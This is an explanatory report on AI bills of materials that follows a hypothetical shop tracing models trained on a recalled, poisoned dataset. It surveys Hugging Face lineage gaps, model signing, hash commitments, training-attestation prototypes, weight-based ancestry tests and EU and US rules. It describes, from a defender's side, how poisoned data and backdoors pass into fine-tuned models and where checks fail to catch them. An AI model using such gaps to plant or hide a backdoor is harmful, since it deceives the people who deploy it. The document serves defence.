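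They next need every model that learned from this copy. The links in the record run from models to datasets, so the search program has to follow them backwards. It finds version 3.2 of the fine-tuned model. It then looks for models that descend from version 3.2 and finds one that the marketing team made for sorting survey answers. The marketing team never downloaded the public dataset, and a search for the dataset's name in its records would have found nothing. The program applies the same rule at each generation:

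affected = trained on a recalled copy, or derived from an affected model

One such link is enough to mark a model as affected, even if the rest of its record is blank. To clear a model, the program needs a complete list of training data for the model and each of its ancestors. If 80% of models had complete lists, and the gaps fell at random, staff could clear a model with two generations of ancestors only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%). CISA wants an SBOM to be complete enough that customers can conclude a flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not listed, but few records of training data are likely to be that complete.

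The base model's training data is unknown, but the shop can still rule out the poisoned copy. Its February record for version 3.1 of its fine-tuned model lists the same base model with the same hash, so the file existed before May and cannot contain anything the attacker added then. The hosted model dates from August, so its developer could have used the poisoned copy. The shop has to ask the provider whether it did, and the provider may decline to answer.

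Staff can also use the February record to make a quick repair. It shows that version 3.1 was trained on an earlier copy of the public dataset, so they can put that version back into service the same day and train a replacement later. They can do this because the shop followed CISA's advice to create a new record for each release and kept the old ones. If staff had overwritten a single record at every update, they could have identified the bad model but not the last good one.

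The search was simple because the recall identified the dataset in the same way as the shop's record. If the fault had been in the archive of forum posts, the program would also have had to follow the link from the archive to the public dataset, which exists only because the publisher documented the dataset's source. A publisher might also announce a recall in a blog post without giving a commit or hash. Staff would then have to work out which versions the recall covers before a program could search for them.

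Version 3.2 went into service on 1 June and sorted customers' messages for five months. The record does not show what actions the version's labels could trigger. Staff have to read the assistant's code to find out whether a label could approve a refund. If it could, they have to check all the refunds from those five months.

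## How complete the records are for public models

The shop's staff traced the recalled dataset because they had recorded what went into their own model. For the open-weight model underneath it, they could record only what its publisher had disclosed, so its training data stayed "unknown". Such gaps are common on Hugging Face, where publishers enter most of this information by hand and can leave it out. They name no source model for about three-quarters of the models there, and no training data for more than nine in ten.

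### A score of 54 out of 100

OWASP maintains a free program that writes an AI bill of materials for a model on Hugging Face. It reads the model's settings, tags and model card, records what it finds in the CycloneDX format and scores the result out of 100. OWASP presents the score as a measure of how well a model's publisher has documented it. According to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), the developers introduced the program earlier that year and then handed it to OWASP so that a wider community could improve it.

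Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran the generator in July for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026). They collected entries for 2,942,466 public models, kept those with more than 100 downloads, and obtained 97,940 records. The mean score was 54.31, and the middle half of the scores lay between 50.9 and 58.1.

The generator sorts its fields into five categories and gives each a weight:

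score = penalty factor × sum of (weight × fields present / fields in the category)

| Category | Weight | Mean share of fields present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External links | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |
| Total before penalty | 100 | | 57.0 |

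The generator deducts 5% from a record's score if five or more "important" fields are missing, and 10% or 20% if "critical" fields are missing. A 5% deduction lowers 57.0 to 54.2, which is very close to the reported mean, so most records probably received it.

A publisher who documents almost nothing still scores 46.6, so an average of 54 does not mean that publishers supplied about half the information. The lowest values that Erfan and colleagues saw in the five categories were 100%, 40%, 71.5%, 6% and 50%. A record with all five would get 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the deduction, which was the lowest score in the study. The average was less than eight points higher. The best score was 68.7, which 269 models shared.

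The required fields account for 20 of those points in every record. They are the file format's name and version, and the record's serial number and version. All four describe the record, so the generator can fill them in without any information about the model. A personal blog post, *Introduction to SBOM, AIBOM and Their Tools* (Hsiang-Jen Li, 2025), reproduces part of the settings from an earlier version of the generator, which require it to include the format's name every time. The 100% result shows that the generator writes valid files.

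### What the fields contained

The counts for individual fields are more informative than the score.

| Field | Records containing it, of 97,940 |
|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 (73.14%) |
| Link to a source-code repository | 57,496 (58.70%) |
| Datasets | 38,542 (39.35%) |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 (16.74%) |
| Link to a research paper | 13,228 (13.50%) |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9,555 (9.76%) |
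| Description with real content | 211 (0.22%) |
| Intended use | 0 |

Nearly every record had text in its description field, but all but 211 of these descriptions were placeholders. A licence, a dataset and a paper were all present in 6,373 records (6.5%), and 18,667 (19%) had none of the three.

Some of these gaps come from the generator. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in every record, but it is implausible that the publishers' documents for nearly 98,000 models all lacked this information. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) cites an analysis of 61,665 model cards that found an ethics section in 16.8% of them. At that rate, about 16,000 of the models in the July study would have had one. The generator probably failed to recognise these sections or to copy them into the right field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction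 rules may affect which fields appear. The placeholder descriptions may have the same cause.

The sample also favours well-documented models, because the download threshold kept only 3.3% of the entries and popular models tend to have fuller documentation. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, by Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), covers 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets collected from Hugging Face in July 2024 without such a threshold. They found a licence for 37.8% of the models and a declared dataset for 9.9%. Publishers may have improved their documentation since then, but the threshold probably explains much of the difference between the two samples.

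For a defender, the most serious omission is that the fields Erfan and colleagues counted include neither the base model nor a hash of the model's files. The shop could have a record with a perfect score and still not know which base model its model was derived from or which copy it had downloaded.

### How one missing link hides everything upstream

Hugging Face has a field for the base model, but publishers can leave it blank and, as *modelDNA* (2026) points out, nobody verifies what they enter. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed this information for a storage system that saves space by keeping only the differences between related models. It was missing so often that they designed the system to work without it.

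| Models counted | Date | Share with a declared base model |
|---|---|---|
| 760,460 models, by Stalnaker and colleagues | July 2024 | 15.4% |
| 2,751,212 models, by Lan and colleagues | March 2026 | 25.8% |
| The most-downloaded fifth of those | March 2026 | 45.7% |

Some records correctly leave the parent field blank, because a model trained from scratch has no parent. About 18,000 models in the 2024 census come from six beginners' exercises in which a program learns to play a simple game. Lan and colleagues put the share of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face at 99.6% by 2025, which is hard to reconcile with that many models trained from scratch. Even so, most models with a blank parent field probably do have a parent.

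Suppose that the base model in the shop's record, small-base, is a shrunken copy of another laboratory's chat model, and that its publisher left the field blank. The cross marks the missing link:

```
web-text --> large-base --> large-chat --X--> small-base --> support-labeller
                                ^                                  ^
                          chat-examples                    tickets and

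customer questions
```

A search that starts from the shop's model stops at small-base. It misses two models (large-chat and large-base) and two datasets (chat-examples and web-text), although their publishers recorded everything correctly. A recall of chat-examples stops at large-chat, so it misses both the shop and the marketing team's survey model, which descends from the shop's. If small-base had a thousand other descendants, the same blank field would hide all of them from the recall.

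DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, was the most frequently declared base model in the 2024 census, listed in the entries of 5,240 models. But Stalnaker and colleagues note that none of the ten most-used base models had a declared parent. Anyone following declared links down from BERT would therefore have missed DistilBERT and the thousands of models below it. Adding BERT as the parent in DistilBERT's entry would have connected them all, so the entries for heavily used models are the best place to start filling gaps.

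A completed base-model field can also fail to identify the model. In 16,477 cases, publishers gave a base model's name without its owner. "Roberta-base" usually means Facebook's model, but 39 other accounts had a model with the same name. Another 2,501 declarations matched no model the researchers could find, and in 675 cases the publisher listed a model as its own base. Hugging Face gives every model a permanent identifier, but Stalnaker and colleagues found no publisher who had used one to refer to a base model. Publishers used account and model names instead, which can pass to a different owner.

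Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, tried to fill some gaps by prediction. Their program uses the repository's tags and the model's configuration file, which the usual loading software requires, to predict the licence and how the publisher made the model from its parent, for example by fine-tuning or compression. Adding the predictions raised the number of chains with a known method from 31,795 to 131,788.

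That is useful for estimating how much information is missing, but entering the predictions in a bill of materials would be risky. The program does not identify a missing parent. It also produces an answer for every model, even when "unknown" would be more accurate, and a predicted licence does not give anyone permission to use anything. A record that included these predictions would have to label them as such.

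### Following licences from dataset to application

When publishers declare their sources, researchers can trace a dataset through a model to the applications that use it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, linked datasets to models using publishers' declarations on Hugging Face, searched public GitHub code for programs that load those models, and compared the licences at each step. They identified 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application.

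In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model for comparing sentences that 1,656 applications in the study rely on, is labelled Apache-2.0, which allows almost any use. But of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence, and three have "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts the work to pass on the same terms. If the shop used this model and copied only the model's own licence into its record, its lawyers would not see the datasets' missing or share-alike licences.

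The 62.3% is a share of chains, and one popular dataset can start thousands of them. The most-used tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model used an unlicensed dataset. A few publishers could therefore remove much of the problem by stating their terms. The 62.3% may be somewhat too high, because Jewitt and colleagues count the label "other" as no licence. For example, they treat the image collection ImageNet-1K as unlicensed, but the 2024 census recorded its licence as "other", a label that publishers also use for custom terms.

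Restrictive terms rarely lasted through to the application at the end of a chain. Share-alike terms did so in 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%), while permissive licences, such as Apache-2.0, did so in 95.1%. Part of that difference is coincidence, because developers often choose a permissive licence for their own code regardless of the dataset's terms. A lost licence label also does not prove a breach, because it is often unclear how a dataset's licence applies to a model trained on it.

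For security, the links between datasets, models and applications matter more than the licences. Jewitt and colleagues traced ImageNet-1K to 243 models and through them to 1,709 applications. If someone found poisoned images in the dataset, its publisher could use these links to warn the applications' developers. Ordinary dependency checkers do not follow links from Hugging Face to GitHub. SPDX and CycloneDX can both store the whole chain, but Jewitt and colleagues know of nothing that fills it in automatically. Their own method covers only models with declared training data, which they put at 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. The other 92.9% could include many more models trained on the same images.

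### Evidence outside the model card

Publishers sometimes disclose a fact without putting it in the field that a generator reads. Stalnaker and colleagues read the documentation of 100 popular models that had no licence tag and found a licence elsewhere for 16 of them, most often on a linked GitHub page.

A model card's text can also name the base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 cases with the structured fields removed. A simple program listed every model named in the card's text, and the list included the correct base model in just over half the cases. But the test used models whose base models were already known, and publishers who leave the base-model field blank may well write less in the card too.

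Xu and colleagues followed the links in model cards to see what else publishers had disclosed. One of their examples is OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. OWASP's generator found the link to the technical paper but reported the model's energy use as missing, because it records the link without reading the paper. The paper reports 131 megawatt-hours for the main stage of training.

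Their October study covers 26 models that can write code, from 10 publishers, and 77 documents about them. They searched the documents for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, from privacy and licensing to energy use and workers' pay. For each document and aspect, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions. The first was whether the document mentioned the subject, and the last was whether it gave something a reader could verify, such as a figure or a link. Every "yes" needed a supporting quotation, and the score is the number of "yes" answers before the first "no".

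| Documents examined | Mean score, of 5 |
|---|---|
| Model card only | 1.77 |
| Plus the publisher's documents listed in structured fields | 2.58 |
| Plus the publisher's documents linked in the card's text | 2.71 |
| Plus other organisations' documents | 2.82 |

The share of cases with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%. Most of the drop came from links in structured fields, which a generator could follow without interpreting prose. Technical papers were particularly useful. For example, none of the 26 model cards used Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions, but several papers gave a figure.

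Adding documents could only raise the scores or leave them unchanged, because Xu and colleagues used the highest-scoring document for each aspect, but the size of the increase is still informative. The language model's scores exactly matched human judgements in an estimated 76% of cases, and two people who independently scored the same sample agreed 79% of the time. All 26 models are official releases, which probably have better documentation than a typical upload.

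Following links also brought in evidence about the wrong model. StarCoder2-15B received full marks for emissions because of a paper that gave figures only for the two smaller StarCoder2 models. The GitHub pages linked from two older Qwen models had been renamed and now described Qwen3. These errors barely changed the averages, but any one of them could mislead a defender investigating the affected model. Xu and colleagues recommend that a bill of materials state which model and version each linked document describes.

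Their results also show that working base-model links can lead to training data missing from a model's own record. Six of the models had been tuned to follow instructions and had records that listed some training data, but five of those records listed only the data from the later tuning. For four of the five, following base-model links for one to three steps led to a record that listed the original training data. The record for the fifth, IBM's Granite 20B, listed the model as its own base, so the link led to no other record.

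A high score in *ES-Trace* means that a publisher made a specific statement, which can still be false. The dependency studies have the same limit because they follow the links that publishers declare. Lan and colleagues warn that users often copy these fields from another model's page, so a complete entry may describe a different model.

None of these percentages applies to the shop's hosted model, which has no public repository for a generator to read. If its provider publishes a technical report, staff could search it as Xu and colleagues did, but they would first have to confirm that the report describes the 20 August version listed in their record.

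## Prototypes that make the records checkable

A bill of materials is a claim by its author. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), points out that users have to take a model card at face value because nothing prevents its publisher from lying. Copying the same statements into SPDX or CycloneDX does not verify them. A customer who wants evidence needs to know whether anyone has altered the record, whether the model file is the one it names, and whether the developer trained that model on the listed data. Signatures and hashes, which developers can already use, settle the first two questions. For the third, researchers have built prototypes that collect evidence during training.

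### Signing a model and checking the signature

An author signs a record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect a later change. Models are harder to sign because they usually consist of many files, some of them tens of gigabytes in size. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that signing each file separately is not enough, because someone could combine correctly signed files that don't belong together, such as new weights and old settings.

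*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that avoids this. The publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list once. The G7 elements do not specify which of a model's files to hash, and a list like this would remove the ambiguity.

Publishers can sign with their own key or through Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the publisher logs in and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records each signing in a public log that can be added to but not changed. The log can't stop a thief from signing a model in the publisher's name, but the publisher can find the entry if someone monitors the log.

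IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, though IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. If the online shop wanted to use one as its new base model, its staff would check the download like this:

1. They download every file in full, because the usual download tool can leave small placeholders where the large files should be.
2. They give the checking program the model's folder, the signature file, and the signer they expect, which is IBM's Granite address as confirmed by IBM's own login service.
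3. The program hashes the files and compares the results with the signed list.
4. It checks that the signature fits the certificate, that Sigstore issued the certificate to the expected signer, and that the public log contains the signing.

Red Hat tried this on a Granite model it had signed. The check succeeded, then failed after Red Hat deleted the model's settings file.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. A stranger can upload an altered copy signed with a personal account, and the program will accept it if staff copy the signer's address from the stranger's page. Staff need to get the address from IBM. Even a signature from the correct signer does not protect users when attackers take over the signing process. On 21 October 2026, seven months after the first LiteLLM compromise, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious version 1.107.0.

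NVIDIA signs its models in the same format, but signing is still uncommon. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, yet Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found signatures on fewer than 2% of models. PyPI withdrew a similar option after few developers used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. With Sigstore, publishers don't have to manage keys, which may lead more of them to sign.

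### Committing to data without publishing it

The shop cannot publish its old support tickets because they contain customers' names and addresses, but it can publish their hash. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for sensitive data. The record holds the dataset's identifier, version, hash, processing steps and access conditions, and the data stays where it is. An auditor who later gets permission to see the tickets can hash them and check that the result matches the hash in the record.

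With a single hash, the auditor needs the whole export to check even one ticket. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a Merkle tree instead. The shop hashes each ticket, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. It then publishes that value. To prove that a ticket was in the set, the shop reveals the ticket and one neighbouring hash from each level. For a million tickets, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with the common SHA-256 method. If the shop sorts the hashes first, it can also prove that a ticket was absent by revealing the two adjacent hashes that the ticket's hash would have fallen between.

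Such a proof of absence covers only exact copies, because a poisoned question that differs from the published example by one comma has a completely different hash. Plain hashes also let an outsider test guesses about short or predictable tickets. Mixing a secret random value into each hash prevents this, but proving absence then requires more complex cryptography. The tree also shows only the data the shop committed to, which may not be the data it used for training.

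Datasets that change are harder to bind to a record. The helpdesk receives new tickets every hour, so a hash of "the support tickets" is out of date almost at once. The shop has to freeze an export, hash it and record its date, and Radanliev and colleagues suggest adding the period for which each version is valid. Some developers train on a stream of data that they never store. Their software could hash each batch as it arrives and add the hash to a growing hash tree, which would give a fixed record of the training batches and their order. But without the batches themselves, an auditor has nothing to compare with those hashes, and a defender cannot search the data for poisoned examples.

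### Recording a training run as it happens

An auditor can't settle the third question by repeating the training. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, note that the same code and data can produce different weights each time, and retraining a large model is very expensive. In principle, a developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the training happened as described without revealing anything about the data. *Laminator* (2024) cites a test on logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model than a neural network, in which one pass through about 262,000 records took 72 seconds, including the proof. Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no such system that worked at the scale of large models.

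The prototypes instead produce a signed record while the training runs. In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), the training platform signs the record. *Laminator*, AICert (Aguirre and Millet) and *Atlas*, which was built at Intel (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), rely on security hardware. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) focuses on signed links between components. Radanliev and colleagues focus on automatic records for secure research environments, where scientists analyse data such as medical records.

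| Prototype | What it records | Whom a customer has to trust | What its makers tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Hashes of the data, base model and trained model; settings and software environment | The platform's operator | Small training jobs on one computer | About 0.4 seconds per record |
| AICert | Hashes of code, data and final weights; the machine's state at start-up | The cloud provider and AICert's own software | Proof of concept for fine-tuning | Not reported |
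| *Laminator* | Hashes of data, settings and trained model; accuracy and dataset statistics | The chip maker and whoever approves the measuring code | Six models with up to 14.7 million parameters | At most 0.32% of training time |
| Atlas | Hashes of what enters and leaves each stage, linked to the stage before | The chip maker and the log's operator | Fine-tuning of BERT and a search-ranking model | Under 8% of training time |
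| TAIBOM | Signed links between data, code, weights and the running system | Everyone who signs a component | Comparison with other formats on paper | Not measured |
| Radanliev and colleagues | Hashes of the model, container and results; name of the dataset | The research environment's operator | 17 data-analysis workflows | 47 milliseconds to check a record, 2.3 seconds to look up known flaws |

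AIBoMGen lets users upload data, a model and settings, but it doesn't let them run their own code, because that code could falsify the record. This restriction limits the prototype to a few standard jobs in TensorFlow. The time needed to produce a record hardly changes with the length of the job, so it added 3% to a 13-second job but less than 0.2% to one of nearly four minutes.

AIBoMGen signs every record with one key, so anyone who stole the key could forge a history for any model. The platform also scans its own containers with Trivy, which attackers poisoned in March 2026 to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest storing the key in dedicated hardware, which would keep it away from tools like Trivy.

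AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component whose registers log what a machine loaded when it started. AICert adds hashes of the training inputs and the final weights to the registers, and the module signs the result. This works with the graphics chips (GPUs) that developers use for training. But the cloud provider supplies the module, which is virtual, so the provider could in principle forge the signed results. Aguirre and Millet add that nobody outside the project had audited AICert and that it handled only public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

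Some claims made for AICert go further than its design allows. Millet writes in *AICert v1.0* that providers can use it to prove they trained a model without copyrighted or biased data. But according to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the certificate shows only that a particular piece of code ran on some data, and users should check the code and data independently.

*Laminator*'s low percentages also leave out the time added by moving training into an enclave. They compare training with and without the signed record, but in both cases inside an enclave on an ordinary processor with no GPU. There, a text model with two million parameters needed 59 hours for five passes through 37,500 film reviews, and the signed record added about an eighth of a second. For a developer who now trains on GPUs, the main slowdown would come from the move into the enclave. Newer GPUs have protected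 modes of their own, and *Laminator* lists support for them as future work.

Atlas comes closest to what the shop needed when it traced the recalled dataset. Each stage's signed record contains the hash of the record before it, so a customer can follow a model back through fine-tuning and training to the preparation of its data. A developer who left out a stage would break the chain. Spoczynski and colleagues describe the 8% figure as preliminary and acknowledge that support for attesting GPUs is incomplete, a serious gap because most of the training happens on GPUs.

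TAIBOM extends the idea to flaws in the training software. An ordinary SBOM for the shop's assistant lists what is running now, and may omit a library that developers used only during training. TAIBOM's links would lead from that library to every model trained with it. Safronov and colleagues compare their design favourably with SPDX and CycloneDX, but understate what those formats can do. For example, they write that SPDX has no specific way to describe a dataset's role, although SPDX 3.0 had introduced its Dataset profile and "trainedOn" relationship the year before. They leave open how to handle a recall, where a signed component turns out to be bad and trust must be withdrawn from everything downstream.

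For datasets too large to sign in full, the proposal is to sign a sample of the data blocks. Suppose the owner signs 1% of the blocks at random, and an attacker later alters 250 documents. If each document is in a different block, the chance that none of those blocks was signed, so the changes go undetected, is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. If all 250 are in one block, the chance is 99%. An attacker who can see which blocks have signatures will avoid them. Hashing the whole dataset may be more practical than the proposal assumes. At the speed *Laminator* reached on the film reviews, hashing a petabyte would take one machine about 23 days, or 100 machines between five and six hours.

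Radanliev and colleagues report the most figures, but few concern training data. Their headline result, 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity", measures how exactly they could rebuild the software environment at another site. Their program found 91.4% of the known flaws in the software. They describe the test environment as simulated in one place but list NHS sites in another, so it is unclear how much of this happened in real use. Their sample record identifies the training data only by a name and a serial number, without the hash they recommend.

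### A true record of bad data

All these systems would accurately record a poisoned dataset. Vandendriessche and colleagues state that malicious but correctly formatted data would pass their checks, and Aguirre and Millet list poisoned data as a problem they have not yet addressed. TAIBOM's comparison table lists data poisoning among the attacks it detects, but the method compares hashes, so it can catch only changes made after somebody signed the data. The shop's public dataset already contained the poisoned questions when the publisher released it. A prototype would have correctly certified that the shop trained version 3.2 of its model on that copy.

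The certificate would still have been useful after the recall. To clear a model, staff need a complete list of its training data, and a developer who writes the list by hand can forget something. A platform that controls the whole run records every input, so a dataset's absence from the list is evidence that the run did not use it. That evidence covers only one run, so the shop could certify its own fine-tuning and still know nothing about the data used to train its base model, unless that model's developer had also used such a system.

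All the tests used models much smaller than commercial ones. The largest models named have two billion parameters, and Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned them for search ranking. Commercial developers train their models across thousands of chips, often with their own code, which AIBoMGen does not allow.

### Inferring a parent from the weights

Most models already on Hugging Face have no such record, and three-quarters name no parent. A defender can instead look for evidence of their ancestry in the weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test of whether two models share an ancestor. The test needs no training data and does not require running either model.

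A language model passes a list of *d* numbers through a series of blocks, and each block adds a correction to the list. In the simplest case, a block computes its correction with one matrix that expands the list and another that shrinks it again. Multiplying the two gives a square matrix **M** with *d* rows. Training tends to build up values along the diagonal of **M** in every model, related or not, so the test first removes that common part:

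remainder = **M** − (average of the diagonal entries) × **I**

Here **I** is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test then measures how closely the remainders of matching blocks in the two models align in direction, and averages the results. Related models score near 1 and independently trained ones near 0.

| Test set | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Result |
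|---|---|---|---|
| Very small networks | 30 | 22 | Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair |
| GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters | 21 | 24 | The same |
| Public models built like LLaMA-2 | 3 | 7 | All ten classified correctly |

The related models included ones that the researchers had fine-tuned, pruned or compressed. Three older ways of comparing weights also separated the very small networks perfectly, so that test was not hard. The new method's score stayed the same when the researchers disguised a copy by reordering and rescaling its internal units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The older methods became less reliable or failed. Tests that compare how two models behave have a different weakness, because a model trained to imitate another can behave like it without inheriting any of its weights.

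The method made no errors, but with so few pairs its true error rate could still be well above zero. Even if the 24 unrelated GPT-2 pairs were fully independent, and they are not, a method that wrongly matched one pair in nine would make no mistakes on them about 6% of the time. The test also sets its threshold at the highest score among models known to be unrelated. With seven such models, the lowest false-alarm rate it can guarantee is one in eight. Guaranteeing 1% would require 99 independently trained models with the same number of layers and the same width, and for most designs nobody has trained that many.

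The test can compare only models with matching designs, so it cannot find some of the links that defenders most want to find. The shop's base model, for example, is a shrunken copy of another laboratory's chat model. The test cannot compare the two if the copy has fewer or narrower layers. Thakur and Khoury also count the two as unrelated if the copy's developer started from fresh weights and trained it on the larger model's answers, even though the copy learned everything from the larger model.

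Where the designs match, the test could help the shop look for undeclared descendants of version 3.2, the poisoned model. A high score would only be a lead, because the test does not show which model came first or whether both came from a third. Version 3.1 and any other model fine-tuned from the same base would probably score high too, although version 3.1 was not trained on the poisoned questions. A low score would suggest that a model had not inherited the backdoor through its weights, but its developer could still have trained it on the same poisoned dataset.

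## Legal duties, demand and objections

Most developers will keep records of a model's history only if a law or a customer requires it. No general rule in the European Union or the United States yet requires a full AI bill of materials. Some laws require ordinary SBOMs, and others require documents about models and training data. The G7 list covers both, but it is voluntary.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

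The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the broadest of these SBOM laws. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply in the EU market and that connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must identify the components in each product and draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format.

The Act defines an SBOM as a record of the components in a product's "software elements", and it defines software as the part of a system that consists of "computer code". Its SBOM provisions do not mention models or datasets. A weight file is mostly numbers, so a manufacturer could argue that it is not code. A regulator could answer that the program is useless without the weights. Training data is harder to fit into the definition, because the manufacturer does not normally ship it with the product.

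Suppose the online shop put its support assistant in a phone app. A free app can fall under the Act if it is part of a commercial activity, and the law firm Noerr notes that the European Commission's guidance discusses banking apps as products with digital elements. The SBOM duty would probably apply to the shop's app like this:

| Part of the assistant | Must the SBOM list it? |
|---|---|
| The app's software packages | Yes, at least the top-level ones |
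| The assistant's code and gateway on the shop's machines | Probably, because the app needs them to work |
| The small model's weights | Unclear |
| The support tickets and public dataset | Probably not, because they are not in the product |
| The hosted model | Probably not, because another company designed and runs it |

The shop would still have to assess the security risks of the whole app and take care when choosing other companies' components. A poisoned model could therefore put the app in breach of the Act even if the SBOM did not have to list the model.

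The Commission may later specify what an SBOM must contain. It could require it to list model files, but it probably could not add training datasets without a change to the Act's definition. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the guidance the Commission published on 27 July as non-binding, though regulators will probably follow it.

The minimum required in an SBOM is low, even for ordinary software. A product built around the LiteLLM gateway could list LiteLLM and leave out Starlette, the web framework whose flaw could help an anonymous visitor run commands on the gateway. Manufacturers don't have to publish the SBOM or give it to customers, but they must show it to a market regulator that makes a reasoned request.

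Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents, including those that could introduce malicious code into users' systems. A poisoned release like LiteLLM 1.107.0 would count as a severe incident if the product was within the Act's scope.

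These reporting duties cover products already on the market, but the SBOM duty will not apply to products placed on the market before December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) reports that some observers argue companies already need good SBOMs to meet the 24-hour deadline. An SBOM would help, but the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploited flaw. A company that doesn't know it ships a component may take weeks to learn of an exploited flaw in it, and the deadline alone does not penalise that delay.

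### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act covers models and data. It requires technical documentation, which Friedman and Leiserson (2026) summarise in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology. The documentation must describe the system's architecture and software components, how the developer trained it, the training datasets and their origins, and the tests. Friedman and Leiserson point out that the Act does not require an AI bill of materials as such. A provider could meet the duty with a long written document that software could not match against a recall.

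These requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The shop's assistant, which answers questions about deliveries, would probably not count as high-risk. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) adds that providers of high-risk systems must give some of this information to the organisations that use them. In June 2026 the law firm said these duties would be binding once they take effect.

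The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This applies to the provider of the shop's hosted model and to developers who release their weights openly. The summary is meant to be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, so developers can name the main collections without giving versions or hashes, and they might leave out a small dataset entirely. After the public dataset was recalled, the shop might learn from such a summary that its provider had used the dataset, but not whether the provider's copy was poisoned.

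If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that Act's security requirements, including the SBOM duty, can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. Even then, the searchable record covers only the software, and the training data is described in a separate document.

### American purchasing rules

According to Morgan Lewis, the White House budget office in January 2026 withdrew its instructions that US federal agencies obtain security attestations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs. Each agency now decides what to require according to risk. The 2021 executive order behind the instructions remains in force.

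Medical devices have a firmer rule. Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for a "cyber device" have had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM covering the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The agency has indicated that it may refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient. Morgan Lewis describes the rule as concerning software components, so a device maker that included an AI model would face much the same uncertainty about weights and data as the shop.

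The Commerce Department reduced the disclosure required by its rule on connected cars after companies objected that the information was sensitive. The department first proposed that carmakers and importers file an SBOM or a list of hardware parts each year. The final rule, effective from March 2025, instead requires them to certify that they have checked their supply chains. They must keep the supporting records, which may include an SBOM, and hand them over on request.

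### What is known about demand

Allan Friedman, who co-wrote the memo, led the US government's work on SBOMs at NTIA and then CISA, and is probably their best-known advocate. But "we aren't using this data well enough," he told the Open Source Security podcast (2026) in June, and asked why only one asset-management tool could take in SBOM data. Its host, Josh Bressers, described an aircraft manufacturer whose suppliers refused to provide SBOMs because the contract did not require them. Bressers, who works for a company that sells SBOM software, also said that more buyers were starting to put the requirement in contracts.

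By September, Friedman saw wide awareness and a fairly healthy market for tools. In RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), a conversation sponsored by a company he advises, he said that firms that once made only SBOM tools had changed direction because customers need to use the records, not just have them. *Software Transparency Is Changing*, his November interview with Schleifer (2026), also discussed what organisations should do with the data once they have it.

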